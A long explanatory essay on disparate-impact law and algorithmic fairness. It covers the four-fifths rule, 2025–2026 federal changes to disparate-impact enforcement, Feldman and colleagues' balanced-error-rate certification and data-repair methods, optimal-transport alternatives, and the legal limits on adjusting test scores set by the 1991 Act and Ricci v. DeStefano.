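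The Civil Rights Act of 1991 lets a court treat a decision process as a single practice if its elements can't be separated for analysis. A hiring model that combines hundreds of features into one score seems a good candidate. This may make it easier to decide what to measure, since the relevant gap would be the one between groups in the model's decisions.

The ratio's largest omission is the legal analysis that follows a finding of disparity. Feldman and colleagues note that "disparate impact itself is not illegal", since an employer can excuse it by business necessity. A test may be lawful with a ratio of 0.5 or unlawful with a ratio of 0.85.

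Machine learning probably makes the business-necessity defence easier to mount. An employer can validate a test by showing that it predicts important parts of the job or correlates significantly with them, and learning algorithms search for such correlations. A firm that trains a model on good records of job performance will therefore largely have its defence in place, however low the ratio. The case would then depend on whether the plaintiffs can produce another model that predicts as well with a smaller gap between groups. A firm that trains its model on past hiring decisions has a weaker defence, because the model only reproduces earlier managers' decisions.

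The ratio is still useful to computer scientists as a screening test, which is how the federal agencies used it, and a low ratio in a large data set is a good reason to look further. But a ratio of 0.81 does not establish that an employer complies with Title VII, and a program that raises the ratio from 0.7 to 0.8 does not necessarily make an unlawful practice lawful.

### Washington turns against the rule

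In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aimed to end the use of disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in a law firm's note to clients, Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The order directed the EEOC and other agencies to give such cases low priority. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers universities and other recipients of federal money. The department could do this without Congress because Congress had never written disparate impact into Title VI.

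Employment is different because of the 1991 Act. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as the EEOC had interpreted them. On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that they were not. It interprets the statute as covering only practices that show a significant likelihood of *intentional* discrimination, and treats unequal results as a tool for finding those practices.

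This changes all three steps, as the table shows.

| Step | Uniform Guidelines | Office of Legal Counsel, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disparity | A ratio below four-fifths is generally evidence of adverse impact | Plaintiffs must show, from the start of the case, that the specific practice caused the gap |
| Business necessity | The employer validates the procedure against the job | The practice need only be a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose, and aptitude tests, SAT scores and background checks are presumed job-related |
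| Alternative | The employer should look for a procedure that is about as valid and has less impact | Plaintiffs must prove that the alternative is equally effective, counting its cost, and a debatable case is not enough |

The second row makes the most difference. Under the usual understanding of the defence, as summarised in the *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) by the advocacy group NWLC, an employer might show that a practice predicts who will perform well. The Office of Legal Counsel would accept a practice that is "rational, convenient, or helpful". It objects that the Guidelines list 34 essential items of documentation for a study that correlates test scores with performance, and that few employers could follow them without expert help.

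The constitutional argument is that if an employer can be liable for a gap alone, its safest course is to adjust decisions by race until the gap is small enough, which is itself discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven threw out a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better on it. The Supreme Court voiced a similar worry in 2015, when it allowed disparate-impact claims in housing but warned of "serious constitutional questions" if liability rested only on a statistical disparity. Definition 1.1 tests only for a statistical disparity, so a court that used it as the whole legal test would be adopting the rule the justices warned against.

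The opinion claims that virtually every employment practice has some adverse impact on some protected group, so the Guidelines bring race into nearly every decision. This claim seems weak because Section 4(D) exists partly to screen out small differences, and the opinion criticizes the validation rules while giving little attention to that threshold. The claim still has some force for small employers, whose ratios can fall below four-fifths by chance.

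The other is its treatment of *Griggs*, where the employees won even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that intent was a serious possibility, since Duke Power had rigidly segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new written test on the day Title VII took effect. But the Court did not infer a motive from those facts. It accepted the lower courts' finding and wrote that the absence of intent "does not redeem" procedures that work as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups, and Congress later put the doctrine into the statute. The best support for the Office's opinion is a more recent case, *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court read a ban on discriminatory results in the Voting Rights Act as covering only cases that raise a strong inference of intentional discrimination. The main open question now is whether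 the justices will read Title VII the same way.

The Office of Personnel Management, which sets the rules for federal hiring, removed the Guidelines from its regulations with effect from 31 July but kept the requirements that hiring procedures be job-related and based on a sound analysis of the job (OPM, 2026). On 8 December the EEOC approved a final rule rescinding the Guidelines, according to *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) from SHRM, the professional association for human resources managers. The vote was 2–1 and the rescission covered the four-fifths rule, according to *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* (2026) from TrustList, a human resources news site.

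On the same day, also by 2–1, the commissioners ended a 1966 requirement that large companies report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers in each job category. Lucas argued that the reports encouraged employers to make decisions based on race and sex, and that the EEOC could still subpoena the data it needs for an investigation. Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat on the commission, replied that "erasing data won't erase discrimination" (NPR, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*, 2026).

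Nobody could calculate an impact ratio from the reports alone, because they showed how many people a company employed but not how many had applied, and a selection rate requires both. Karla Gilbride, the EEOC's general counsel under President Biden, told NPR that investigators used the reports to decide where to look. Without them, the agency will find it harder to identify companies whose ratios are worth calculating.

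### What survives

The EEOC can withdraw its own regulation, but only Congress can repeal the 1991 Act and only the courts can strike it down, so the three steps are still law. The June opinion binds only the EEOC, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green explains in *The Death of Disparate Impact*, and workers can still bring their own cases under Title VII. State-law claims also survive, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). But the EEOC has stopped investigating disparate impact, so workers have to find a lawyer and gather the statistics themselves.

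Judges may keep using the four-fifths ratio as evidence. Christopher Patrick, an employment lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, pointed out before the December vote that courts still cited the Guidelines as the standard approach. A judge who found the ratio persuasive before the vote has no obvious reason to change their mind, though employers will argue that the government has disowned it.

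With the rule gone, employers also lose an official figure to aim for. A firm whose ratios were all above four-fifths could generally expect federal agencies to leave it alone, and it could design its hiring around that number. Firms can still be sued over a gap of any size.

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced its own rule, Local Law 144, which does not depend on the federal one. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must commission an independent audit every year and publish a summary of the results. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the most selected group, as in section 4(D). If the tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of them, such as Hispanic women.

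The city set no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although the published figure may help a rejected candidate who wants to sue. The auditor doesn't have to test for statistical significance or check whether the tool predicts job performance.

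## Can a data set be certified free of disparate impact?

An impact ratio describes past decisions, but Feldman and colleagues wanted a guarantee before any were made. Their test requires only the applicants' data. If the data pass, no classifier that uses them is supposed to have disparate impact, whatever outcome it predicts.

A classifier can't treat two groups very differently unless its input data differ between them. Suppose a firm, using only the features X, hires most applicants from group a and few from group b. Anyone who sees its decisions can then guess each applicant's group fairly well, by guessing a for the people it hired and b for the rest. So if nobody can guess the group from X, no classifier that uses only X can produce a large disparity.

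### Alice and Bob

Feldman and colleagues present the test as a problem for two people. Alice, an employer, uses an algorithm to choose applicants. The law forbids her to use the protected attribute G, and she says she uses only X. Bob has to check that her algorithm would not expose her to a claim of disparate impact. He has her data but not the algorithm, which she can therefore keep secret.

Bob has to trust that Alice is not secretly using G. If X reveals nothing about G but Alice looks up the applicants' photographs, she can hire only from group a while holding a valid certificate. Feldman and colleagues say their certificate doesn't depend on her intentions, because a proxy can do the same damage as G itself. That argument applies only to data with good proxies, and data that pass the test have none.

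### From a ratio to an error rate

Bob needs a measure of how well someone can guess G. Ordinary accuracy is misleading when the groups differ in size. If 90% of applicants belong to group a, a predictor that always guesses a is right 90% of the time. The *balanced error rate* (BER) is the plain average of the share of group a that the predictor assigns to b and the share of group b that it assigns to a. Always guessing a gives (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5, the same as flipping a coin. A perfect predictor has a BER of 0.

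Theorem 4.1 connects the balanced error rate (BER) to the four-fifths rule. In the argument below, β is the share of group b that a classifier selects, and s is the share of group a that it selects.

1. Turn the classifier into a predictor of G by guessing a for everyone it selects and b for everyone it rejects.
2. This predictor is wrong about 1 − s of group a and β of group b, so its BER is (1 − s + β) / 2, or 1/2 − (s − β) / 2.
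3. Disparate impact means that β / s is at most 0.8. Then s is at least 1.25β, and the gap s − β is at least β/4.
4. The BER is therefore at most 1/2 − β/8.

If a firm selects 20% of group b and 25% of group a, the ratio of the selection rates is exactly 0.8. A predictor that guesses group a for everyone selected and group b for everyone else is wrong about 75% of group a and 20% of group b. Its balanced error rate (BER) is therefore 0.475, which equals 1/2 − 0.2/8.

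The argument also works in reverse. Given a predictor with a BER of 1/2 − β/8 or less, Alice could select everyone it assigns to group a. Her selection rate for group a would then exceed her rate for group b by at least β/4. If her rate for group b were β, the ratio of group b's rate to group a's would be 0.8 or less. Feldman and colleagues conclude that a data set allows disparate impact if and only if someone can predict G from X with a BER of at most 1/2 − β/8.

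The second step shows that the BER measures the *difference* between two selection rates, while the four-fifths rule concerns their ratio. β converts one into the other, so the source of β matters a great deal.

### Running the test

Bob estimates β from the decisions recorded in the data and calculates the threshold. He then trains a predictor of G from X and measures its BER. If the BER is above the threshold, he certifies the data.

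Feldman and colleagues use a support vector machine as the predictor. It computes a weighted sum of a person's features and compares the sum with a cutoff. Training looks for weights that leave a wide margin between the groups, with a penalty for each person who lands inside the margin or on the wrong side. The standard version counts everybody equally, so it has the same problem as ordinary accuracy. Feldman and colleagues divide each person's penalty by twice the size of that person's group, so that the two groups count equally overall. With 900 people in group a and 100 in group b, each member of b counts nine times as much as each member of a. Finding the weights with the lowest BER is NP-hard (no known method does it efficiently in every case), so they use the penalties as a stand-in for BER.

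If Alice's data set fails the test, somebody may be able to build a classifier with disparate impact from it. Her own classifier may not have disparate impact, so failing the test doesn't show that she has done anything wrong.

### Which classifiers does the certificate cover?

Feldman and colleagues intend the certificate to cover any classifier, including one that predicts a different outcome from the one in the data. But they calculate β, the share of group b selected, from the recorded decisions, and a different classifier may select a very different share.

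Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply to a firm, and the groups are identical except that 20 applicants from group a and none from group b belong to a sailing club. The best possible predictor guesses a for the club members and b for everyone else, with a BER of (0.98 + 0) / 2 = 0.49. If past decisions selected 20% of group b, the threshold is 0.475, so Bob certifies the data because the BER is above it. The firm could still hire only the club members, taking 2% of group a and nobody from group b, for an impact ratio of 0.

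The table shows what happens if the firm hires all the club members and then fills its remaining jobs by lottery among everyone else.

| Group b selected | Group a selected | Impact ratio | BER | Threshold at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 21.6% | 0.93 | 0.4920 | 0.4750 |
| 10% | 11.8% | 0.85 | 0.4910 | 0.4875 |
| 5% | 6.9% | 0.72 | 0.4905 | 0.4938 |
| 0% | 2.0% | 0 | 0.4900 | 0.5000 |

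The BER barely changes while the ratio falls sharply. The theorem is correct in every row if the threshold uses that row's own selection rate. Del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018) state it this way in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, with a separate threshold for each classifier. They also prove that the lowest possible BER is half of one minus the total variation distance between the distributions of the two groups' features. Bob can therefore calculate from the best predictor's BER the largest gap in selection rates that any classifier could produce.

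Bob may also refuse to certify a harmless data set if he uses one β for every classifier. Suppose the only feature is whether a person has a driving licence, which 66% of group a and 60% of group b do. The best BER is 0.47, below the threshold of 0.475 for β = 0.2, so Bob refuses to certify the data. But no classifier that uses the licence can have a ratio below about 0.91 for group b.

Bob could fix the worst of this by stating the certificate's range. If his best predictor has a BER of ε, the certificate is valid for classifiers that select more than a fraction 4 − 8ε of group b. For a BER of 0.49 that is 8%, and for 0.45 it is 40%. A certificate with an 8% floor would be useful to a bank that approves half its applicants, but nearly useless to a firm that hires one in fifty. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, show that a classifier's ratio can't exceed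 twice its BER. Bob can therefore refuse to certify the data without knowing β if the best predictor has a BER of 0.4 or less.

Feldman and colleagues recognize that the bound weakens as β falls and gives no information when β reaches 0. They describe how a company under investigation might exploit this by interviewing many applicants from the protected group without hiring them, which lowers the share it selects. This trick seems weaker than they suggest. Suppose the company hires 25 of 100 interviewees from group a and 20 of 100 from group b, then interviews another 300 people from group b and rejects them all. Its selection rate for group b falls to 5%, the ratio of the two selection rates falls from 0.8 to 0.2, and the BER of its decisions falls from 0.475 to 0.40, so group membership is easier to predict from the decisions. To avoid detection, the company would also have to keep its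 selection rate for group a low, as the firm with the sailing club does.

Menon and Williamson offer a test whose threshold does not depend on β. Their weighted error is 4/9 times the share of group a that the classifier rejects plus 5/9 times the share of group b that it selects. A classifier's ratio is at least 0.8 exactly when this error is at least 4/9. The rule that hires only club members has an error of 4/9 × 0.98, or about 0.436, which is below 4/9, so it fails.

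This test is strict. Rejecting everyone gives an error of 4/9, so a data set passes only if no classifier does better than that. This means every combination of features must be at least 0.8 times as common in group b as in group a, because otherwise selecting exactly the people with that combination would have disparate impact. (This is a one-sided version of the log-ratio distance that Dwork and colleagues use to compare lotteries.) When a data set has dozens of features, most combinations occur once or never, so Bob can't check them one by one.

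### How good is the predictor?

Both tests need the best possible predictor, and Feldman and colleagues explicitly assume one, but Bob has only the best predictor he could train. Suppose one office gives its applicants odd reference numbers, another gives even ones, and the offices serve different groups. A linear support vector machine can separate high numbers from low ones but not odd from even, so its BER is about 0.5. A classifier that can learn the odd-even pattern could select everyone in one group and reject everyone in the other.

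Feldman and colleagues are optimistic that as algorithms get better at finding subtle patterns, they will also get better at detecting bias. That is right if the auditor's tools keep up with the employer's. But a weak predictor makes the data look safe, so an employer who wants a certificate has a reason to choose an auditor with poor tools.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, show how misleading it can be to rely on one predictor. They trained a neural network to classify tweets as positive or negative while hiding the writer's race from a second network, which was trained to predict it. (The race labels were estimated from location and word choice.) At one point in training, the second network was right 49.0% of the time, no better than chance. A new network with the same design, trained on the same data, then reached 56.0%, and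 59.7% on tweets that had not been used in the original training. The groups were equal in size, so 56% accuracy is a BER of 0.44. An auditor who relied on the original predictor would have certified the data at any selection rate, but a BER of 0.44 supports a certificate only at selection rates above 48%. This case is harder than most because the first network had been trained to defeat that particular predictor, but an employer who knew which predictor Bob used could do the same.

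A limited sample can make certification impossible even with a perfect learning method. In *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations*, Gitiaux and Rangwala (2020) study an organisation that transforms its data before release and wants to certify the largest gap between groups that any later classifier could produce. If the transformation keeps different records distinct, no sample size is enough for all populations. Suppose a coin flip assigns each possible record to group a or group b. The record then determines the group completely, but someone who has seen 1,000 records still knows nothing about the group of a person with a new one. They prove that certification from a sample works when the *χ² mutual information*, a measure of how much the released data reveal about the originals, is finite.

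They make it finite by adding random noise, which blurs similar records together. The auditor's expected error then shrinks with the square root of the sample size. If the noise is as large as the largest record, their bound on the error is about 21 percentage points with 1,000 people per group and 2 points with 100,000.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, build the uncertainty into the procedure. They use part of the data to design the transformation and train a predictor of G, and the rest to calculate an upper confidence limit for the gap. They release the transformed data only if the limit is below the user's chosen threshold, and otherwise report that they found no solution. This is a clear improvement on comparing one estimate with one threshold. But their proof assumes that the predictor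 is the best possible, and the guarantee limits the difference in selection rates rather than their ratio, so a limit of 5 percentage points would let a firm select 5% of group a and none of group b.

### Auditing one model

If Alice lets Bob run her model on data of his choice, he can measure how much it relies on G. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016), which shares three authors with Feldman et al. (2015), gives a method called *gradient feature auditing*. To measure the influence of race, Bob uses a version of Feldman and colleagues' data repair to change all the other features just enough that they no longer predict race. He then runs the model on the altered data without retraining it. The drop in accuracy is the *indirect influence* of race, which includes its effect through proxies. Bob can also alter the data in ten steps and track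 the fall in accuracy, hence the word "gradient".

Simpler audits miss proxies because they scramble a feature and check only whether the predictions get worse. Adler and colleagues trained a decision tree on artificial data in which feature B was twice feature A and feature C was minus A. The tree used only A, so scrambling B or C did not change its accuracy. When they removed B or C with their own method, accuracy fell from 100% to 53%, because removing either one also removes the information in A.

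Adler and colleagues also audited a decision tree that predicted incomes in US census data. With race removed, the tree gave the same prediction as before for 92% of people, compared with 87% with sex removed and 56% with capital gains removed. We can't tell from these percentages whether the tree has disparate impact. If most of the 8% of predictions that changed when race was removed were for members of a small minority, race could matter a great deal for that minority. The method also alters one feature at a time, so Adler and colleagues can't guarantee that it removes all of an attribute's influence.

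Marx, Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Influence*, extend the audit to single decisions, so that a rejected applicant could learn how much sex contributed, directly or through proxies. They train a network to rewrite each record as the protected attribute plus features independent of it. *Shapley values*, a standard method for dividing a prediction among its inputs, then give the attribute's share. They also train a second network to recover the attribute from the independent features. If this network is too weak to detect what remains there, the audit understates the attribute's influence. They therefore report, with each audit, how well the second network could recover the attribute and how accurately they could reconstruct the original record.

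## How does the repair change the data, and what does it leave behind?

If a data set fails the certification test, Feldman and colleagues offer to alter it until nobody can tell the groups apart. They change only the features X and leave the protected attribute and the recorded outcomes as they are. The repair handles one feature at a time:

1. Rank the people in each group on the feature.
2. For each rank, find the value at that rank in every group, and take the median of these values.
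3. Give everyone at that rank the median.

Their illustration uses invented SAT scores. Men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50, and women average 550 with a standard deviation of 100. A man with 500 and a woman with 750 are both two standard deviations above their own group's average, so they have the same rank. The median of two numbers is their midpoint, so both scores become 625. After the repair, each group averages 475 with a standard deviation of 75. (The figure's caption puts these two people at the 95th percentile, but two standard deviations is the 97.7th. At the 95th, the scores would be about 482 and 714, and both would become 598.)

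| Position in own group | Man | Woman | Both, full repair | Man, half repair | Woman, half repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16th percentile | 350 | 450 | 400 | 375 | 425 |
| 50th percentile | 400 | 550 | 475 | 437.5 | 512.5 |
| 84th percentile | 450 | 650 | 550 | 500 | 600 |
| 97.7th percentile | 500 | 750 | 625 | 562.5 | 687.5 |

The repair keeps the order within each group, because scores rise with rank among both men and women, and so does the median of the two. But it can change the order between groups. A man with 480 goes up to 595 and a woman with 650 goes down to 550, which puts him ahead of her. That is unfair to her unless the test understates men's ability by this much, so the repair relies on Friedler and colleagues' "we're all equal" assumption.

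The median also keeps the total change as small as possible. Suppose the values at some rank are 400, 500 and 700 in three groups. Moving them all to the median, 500, takes 300 points of movement in total, while moving them to the average, 533, takes 333. Using the median at every rank gives the distribution with the smallest total earthmover distance to the groups. With only two groups, any point between the two values gives the same total. In the SAT example the groups are about 150 points apart, and the repair moves each by 75 on average. Leaving the women's scores alone and raising the men's by 150 would give the same total.

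Real data are less smooth than bell curves. In their experiments, Feldman and colleagues divide each group into as many buckets as the smallest group has members, and everyone in a bucket gets the same repaired value. With 900 men and 100 women, nine men share each value. The method can repair for race and sex together by treating each combination as a separate group, but if the smallest combination has five members, each repaired feature can have at most five different values. Because the method needs a ranking, they delete features with no natural order, such as occupation. An employer who puts occupation back afterwards also restores whatever it reveals about group membership.

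### Partial repair

Full repair may remove information an employer needs to make good predictions, so Feldman and colleagues offer two versions of partial repair, in which the employer chooses a strength λ between 0 (no change) and 1 (full repair).

*Geometric* repair moves each value a fraction λ of the way to its fully repaired value. At λ = 0.5, the man's 500 becomes 562.5 and the woman's 750 becomes 687.5. The repair keeps the order of values within each group, and the earthmover distance from the original data grows in proportion to λ.

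*Combinatorial* repair moves a value by places in a sorted list rather than by distance on a scale. Suppose the values at some rank in five groups are 400, 450, 500, 600 and 800, so the median is 500. A half-strength repair moves 800 halfway from fifth place to third, so it becomes 600. Geometric repair would make it 650. With few groups this list is very short, so in their experiments Feldman and colleagues use the list of all values that the feature takes in the data. Combinatorial repair never produces a value that nobody has, such as 2.5 children, but it can reverse the order of two people in the same group. Feldman and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that the data become steadily fairer as λ rises.

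A half-strength repair can remove much less than half of the disparate impact. If a college admits everyone who scores at least 600, it admits 31% of the women and almost none of the men. After half-strength geometric repair, it admits 16% of the women and 0.5% of the men, an impact ratio of 0.03. The ratio reaches 0.8 only when λ is about 0.97.

An example from del Barrio and colleagues is more extreme. Suppose scores in one group are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and scores in the other between 10 and 11. After a 90% repair, they run from 4.5 to 5.5 and from 5.5 to 6.5. The groups still don't overlap, so a classifier can still tell them apart perfectly. The same can happen for any λ below 1 if the groups start far enough apart, because geometric repair reduces the distance between groups without necessarily making them overlap.

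Their alternative is *random repair*, in which a biased coin decides whether each person gets the fully repaired value (with probability λ) or keeps the original. At λ = 0.9, at least 90% of each group follows the same distribution, so no classifier's selection rates can differ between groups by more than 10 percentage points. *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020) also prefers random repair for this reason. But this guarantee, like Luo and colleagues', does not limit the ratio of selection rates, which can be zero if an employer selects only from the unrepaired 10%.

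Random repair can also change the order of scores within a group. If the coin flip leaves one man's score at 500 and raises another man's from 480 to 595, the weaker candidate ends up ranked higher by chance.

Del Barrio and colleagues compared the two methods on the US census income data. For logistic regression, random repair needed a strength of 0.3 to bring the confidence interval for women's impact ratio up to 0.8, and geometric repair needed 0.55. For a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, both methods needed 0.5.

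### Two tests that give the groups away

Feldman and colleagues prove that full repair makes it impossible to predict the group, but their proof assumes a single feature. When the data has several, they repair each one separately, and combinations of the repaired features can still reveal the group.

Suppose a firm gives a written test and an oral test to 100 people from each group, and each result is either high or low.

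| | High on both | Low on both | High written, low oral | Low written, high oral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group a | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Group b | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Half of each group did well on the written test and half did well on the oral test, so each feature already has the same distribution in both groups and the repair changes nothing. But the two results match for everyone in group a and differ for everyone in group b. If the firm hires the people who did well on both tests, it hires half of group a and nobody from group b.

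The certification test would also miss this. On these data, Feldman and colleagues' support vector machine gives both tests a weight of zero and predicts the same group for everyone, so its balanced error rate is 0.5 and the data pass. Yet the firm's hiring rule, which is also a weighted sum with a cutoff, predicts group with an error rate of 0.25.

Real features are rarely this extreme, but the same thing happens to a lesser degree whenever two features are more strongly correlated in one group than in the other. Suppose a college adds up two repaired test scores and admits the applicants with the highest totals. If the scores are strongly correlated among men and uncorrelated among women, the men's totals are more spread out, so a larger share of men than women have very high totals.

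### Repairing whole records

Del Barrio and colleagues therefore repair all the features together. (Later work cites their paper as Paula Gordaliza's, because she is listed first on the 2019 conference version.) They treat each group as a cloud of points, with one axis for each feature, and move both clouds to their *Wasserstein barycentre*, the distribution with the smallest average squared distance from the groups, weighted by group size. Because the distances are squared, the repair uses an average where Feldman and colleagues use a median. The two methods give the same result if there is only one feature and the two groups are the same size. If nine applicants in ten were men, however, the man's 500 and the woman's 750 would both become 525 instead of 625, so the woman's value would move nine times as far as the man's.

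In the two-test example, joint repair pairs each person in group a with someone in group b and gives both the average of their records. One of the cheapest ways to do this pairs people with the same written result. Everyone then keeps their written result and gets a middling oral result. The two groups are now identical, and a firm that hires the people with high written results takes half of each. But the oral test has become useless. (Pairing people by their oral results costs the same and would make the written test useless instead.)

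When the groups differ in size, each person must be matched with fractions of several others. Averaging those matches into one new record leaves the groups slightly different. To make them identical, del Barrio and colleagues split each person into several weighted copies, one for each match. They tested both versions on five numerical features of the census data and compared them with repairing one feature at a time.

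| Repair | Impact ratio, logistic regression | Impact ratio, random forest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| One feature at a time | 0.94 | 1.09 |
| Whole records, one new record per person | 0.94 | 1.10 |
| Whole records, weighted copies | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Repairing one feature at a time did about as well here as the simpler version of joint repair, so the gap in the method did little harm. However, the test was easy because Del Barrio and colleagues trained the models on unrepaired records and repaired only the test records, so the models could not learn patterns that survive the repair. A model trained on repaired records might learn them. The ratio in the last row is exactly 1 by construction, because the weighted copies are the same for men and women. A drawback of using copies is that a model may approve some of a person's copies and reject others, so a bank would need something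 like a lottery to decide.

Joint repair also no longer guarantees that people in the same group keep their order on each feature, because someone's new written score can depend on their oral score. It requires an estimate of how all the features vary together, and most combinations of features are too rare for a good estimate.

Later work has mostly tried to make the barycentre easier to compute or to apply it more widely. *A General Approach to Fairness with Optimal Transport* also moves the groups to a common distribution, but aims to change an existing unfair model as little as possible. *Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation* (2025) proposes repairing the features and the recorded outcomes together. That could help if the outcomes are biased too, but it abandons Feldman and colleagues' principle of leaving outcomes unchanged.

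*Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026) compares many ways of computing the barycentre by training a logistic regression on the data each one repairs. Most of them made the model fairer. Methods that use neural networks tended to preserve accuracy but leave some of the gap between groups, while methods that work directly on the data points tended to remove more of the gap but lose accuracy. The guarantee of joint repair therefore applies to an exact barycentre, and the approximations feasible for large data sets may fall short of it.

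In 2012, Dwork and colleagues had already described a way to change all of a person's features together. Their "fair affirmative action" matched people in the protected group to stand-ins from outside it. The stand-ins are real people with complete records, so no combination of features can reveal who belongs to the protected group. Only the protected group's data change, and for two groups and one feature this takes the same amount of change as moving both groups to a midpoint.

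Dwork and colleagues' method gives similar protected people similar stand-ins, while Feldman and colleagues' repair keeps people in order but can stretch or shrink the distances between them. In the SAT example, two men 10 points apart end up 15 apart, and two women 10 apart end up 7.5 apart. The repair has the advantage of needing no similarity metric, and the employer can train any classifier on the repaired data.

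### Knowing the group when deciding

An employer who uses the repair must know each new applicant's group, because the repair starts from the applicant's rank within it. Feldman and colleagues delete the protected attribute before training, but they note that the repair process "does still get to know" it. For example, a man and a woman who both score 500 get repaired scores of 625 and 437.5, respectively.

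The employer can't avoid this by repairing only the training data. If a model learned a cutoff of 625 from repaired scores and the employer applied that cutoff to raw scores, the employer would accept about 23% of the women and almost none of the men.

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, argue that using the protected attribute openly is often better than trying to avoid it. They criticise methods that use the attribute during training but hide it from the finished model. Such a model can narrow the gap between groups only by favouring features that correlate with group membership, whether or not they matter for the job.

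Lipton and colleagues demonstrate this with invented hiring data. Past hiring depended only on work experience, and men averaged 11 years of it while women averaged 5. Women also had longer hair. A method of this kind nearly equalised the hiring rates by favouring long hair. It rejected several women with more than 12 years of experience because their hair was short, and accepted some less experienced men because theirs was long. Lipton and colleagues then tried the method on real applications to a master's programme, after adding artificial bias against women to the admissions records. The method turned 43 acceptances into rejections, and 5 of the 43 students were women whose other features resembled those of male applicants.

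They propose using a separate cutoff for each group instead. They prove that, when the true probabilities of success are known, this is the most accurate way to reach a given impact ratio. It also preserves the ranking within each group, and the employer can set the cutoffs so that no member of the disadvantaged group does worse than before.

Lipton and colleagues mention Feldman and colleagues' method only in a list of alternatives, but their argument partly supports it. With one feature, a cutoff of 625 on repaired scores is the same as a cutoff of 500 for men and 750 for women, so the repair has the advantages of separate cutoffs, and hair length can't affect the result.

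When the data has several features, the repair equalises all of them, including those on which the disadvantaged group is ahead. If women have lower test scores than men but better grades, the repair raises the women's test scores and lowers their grades. A woman who would have got the job because of her grades might then be turned down.

### The ban on adjusting scores

Adjusting test scores by race is an old idea. In *Bushey v. New York State Civil Service Com'n* (1983), a federal court described how New York's civil service commission had raised minority candidates' scores on an exam for prison captains, apparently to head off a lawsuit over disparate impact. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 outlawed this practice along with race-norming. The provision, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 42* (2011), prohibits employers from adjusting the scores of employment-related tests, using "different cutoff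 scores for" them or otherwise altering their results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

An employer who repaired test scores by race or sex would violate this text. Calling the adjustment "data preparation" would not avoid the ban, because the repair is equivalent to using separate cutoffs, which the text also forbids.

The Wisconsin Attorney General's *80 Op. Att'y Gen. 264* (1992) concluded that the ban did not stop the state from using "expanded certification", which added candidates from under-represented groups to the list that hiring managers could consider. But that opinion concerns how an employer uses the results, while the repair changes the scores themselves.

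Not every feature is a test, so an employer could argue that years of experience or distance from the workplace fall outside Title VII's ban on adjusting test scores by race. But raising one applicant's recorded experience because of his race could still be disparate treatment under the rest of Title VII. The ban does not cover lending or college admissions, although other laws limit the use of race there.

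The ban also leaves room for using the repair to study a model. Adler and colleagues repair data to measure how much a model depends on race, which doesn't affect anyone's application.

### Ricci v. DeStefano

The U.S. Supreme Court's 2009 decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano* mostly rules out the defence that an employer had to correct a test with disparate impact because it could otherwise be sued under the same statute.

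In New Haven's exam for fire captains, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of black candidates and 37.5% of Hispanic candidates. In the exam for lieutenants, the rates were 58.1%, 31.6% and 20%. The impact ratios ranged from 0.34 to 0.59, all far below four-fifths. The city threw out the results and promoted nobody. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter who had passed then sued for disparate treatment.

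The Court ruled for the firefighters. It held that an employer can take a race-based step to avoid disparate impact only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. A low impact ratio satisfies only the first of the three steps in a disparate-impact case, and the Court found no strong evidence that the city would have lost on the other two.

The Court also considered milder corrections. The city could have given the oral exam more weight, changing the written/oral split from 60/40 to 30/70. It could also have used *banding*, which rounds scores to whole numbers and treats candidates with the same rounded score as tied. The Court said that the new weights might well have violated the 1991 ban, and that banding would have done so if the city had adopted it after seeing the results in order to make minority scores look higher. Repairing the scores would have been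 a more direct adjustment than either. Feldman and colleagues used this same exam as one of their three test data sets, so in one experiment they make a correction that New Haven could not lawfully have made. They acknowledge that the case presents "an interesting circularity" for any repair.

The best reply to Ricci is to act before the test is given. The Court said that Title VII allows an employer to consider, at that stage, how to design a test so that everyone has a fair opportunity. The employer could then drop a question or feature that widens the gap between groups without improving predictions. But the repair doesn't fit easily into this exception, because it keeps adjusting each applicant's score according to their group after the design is finished.

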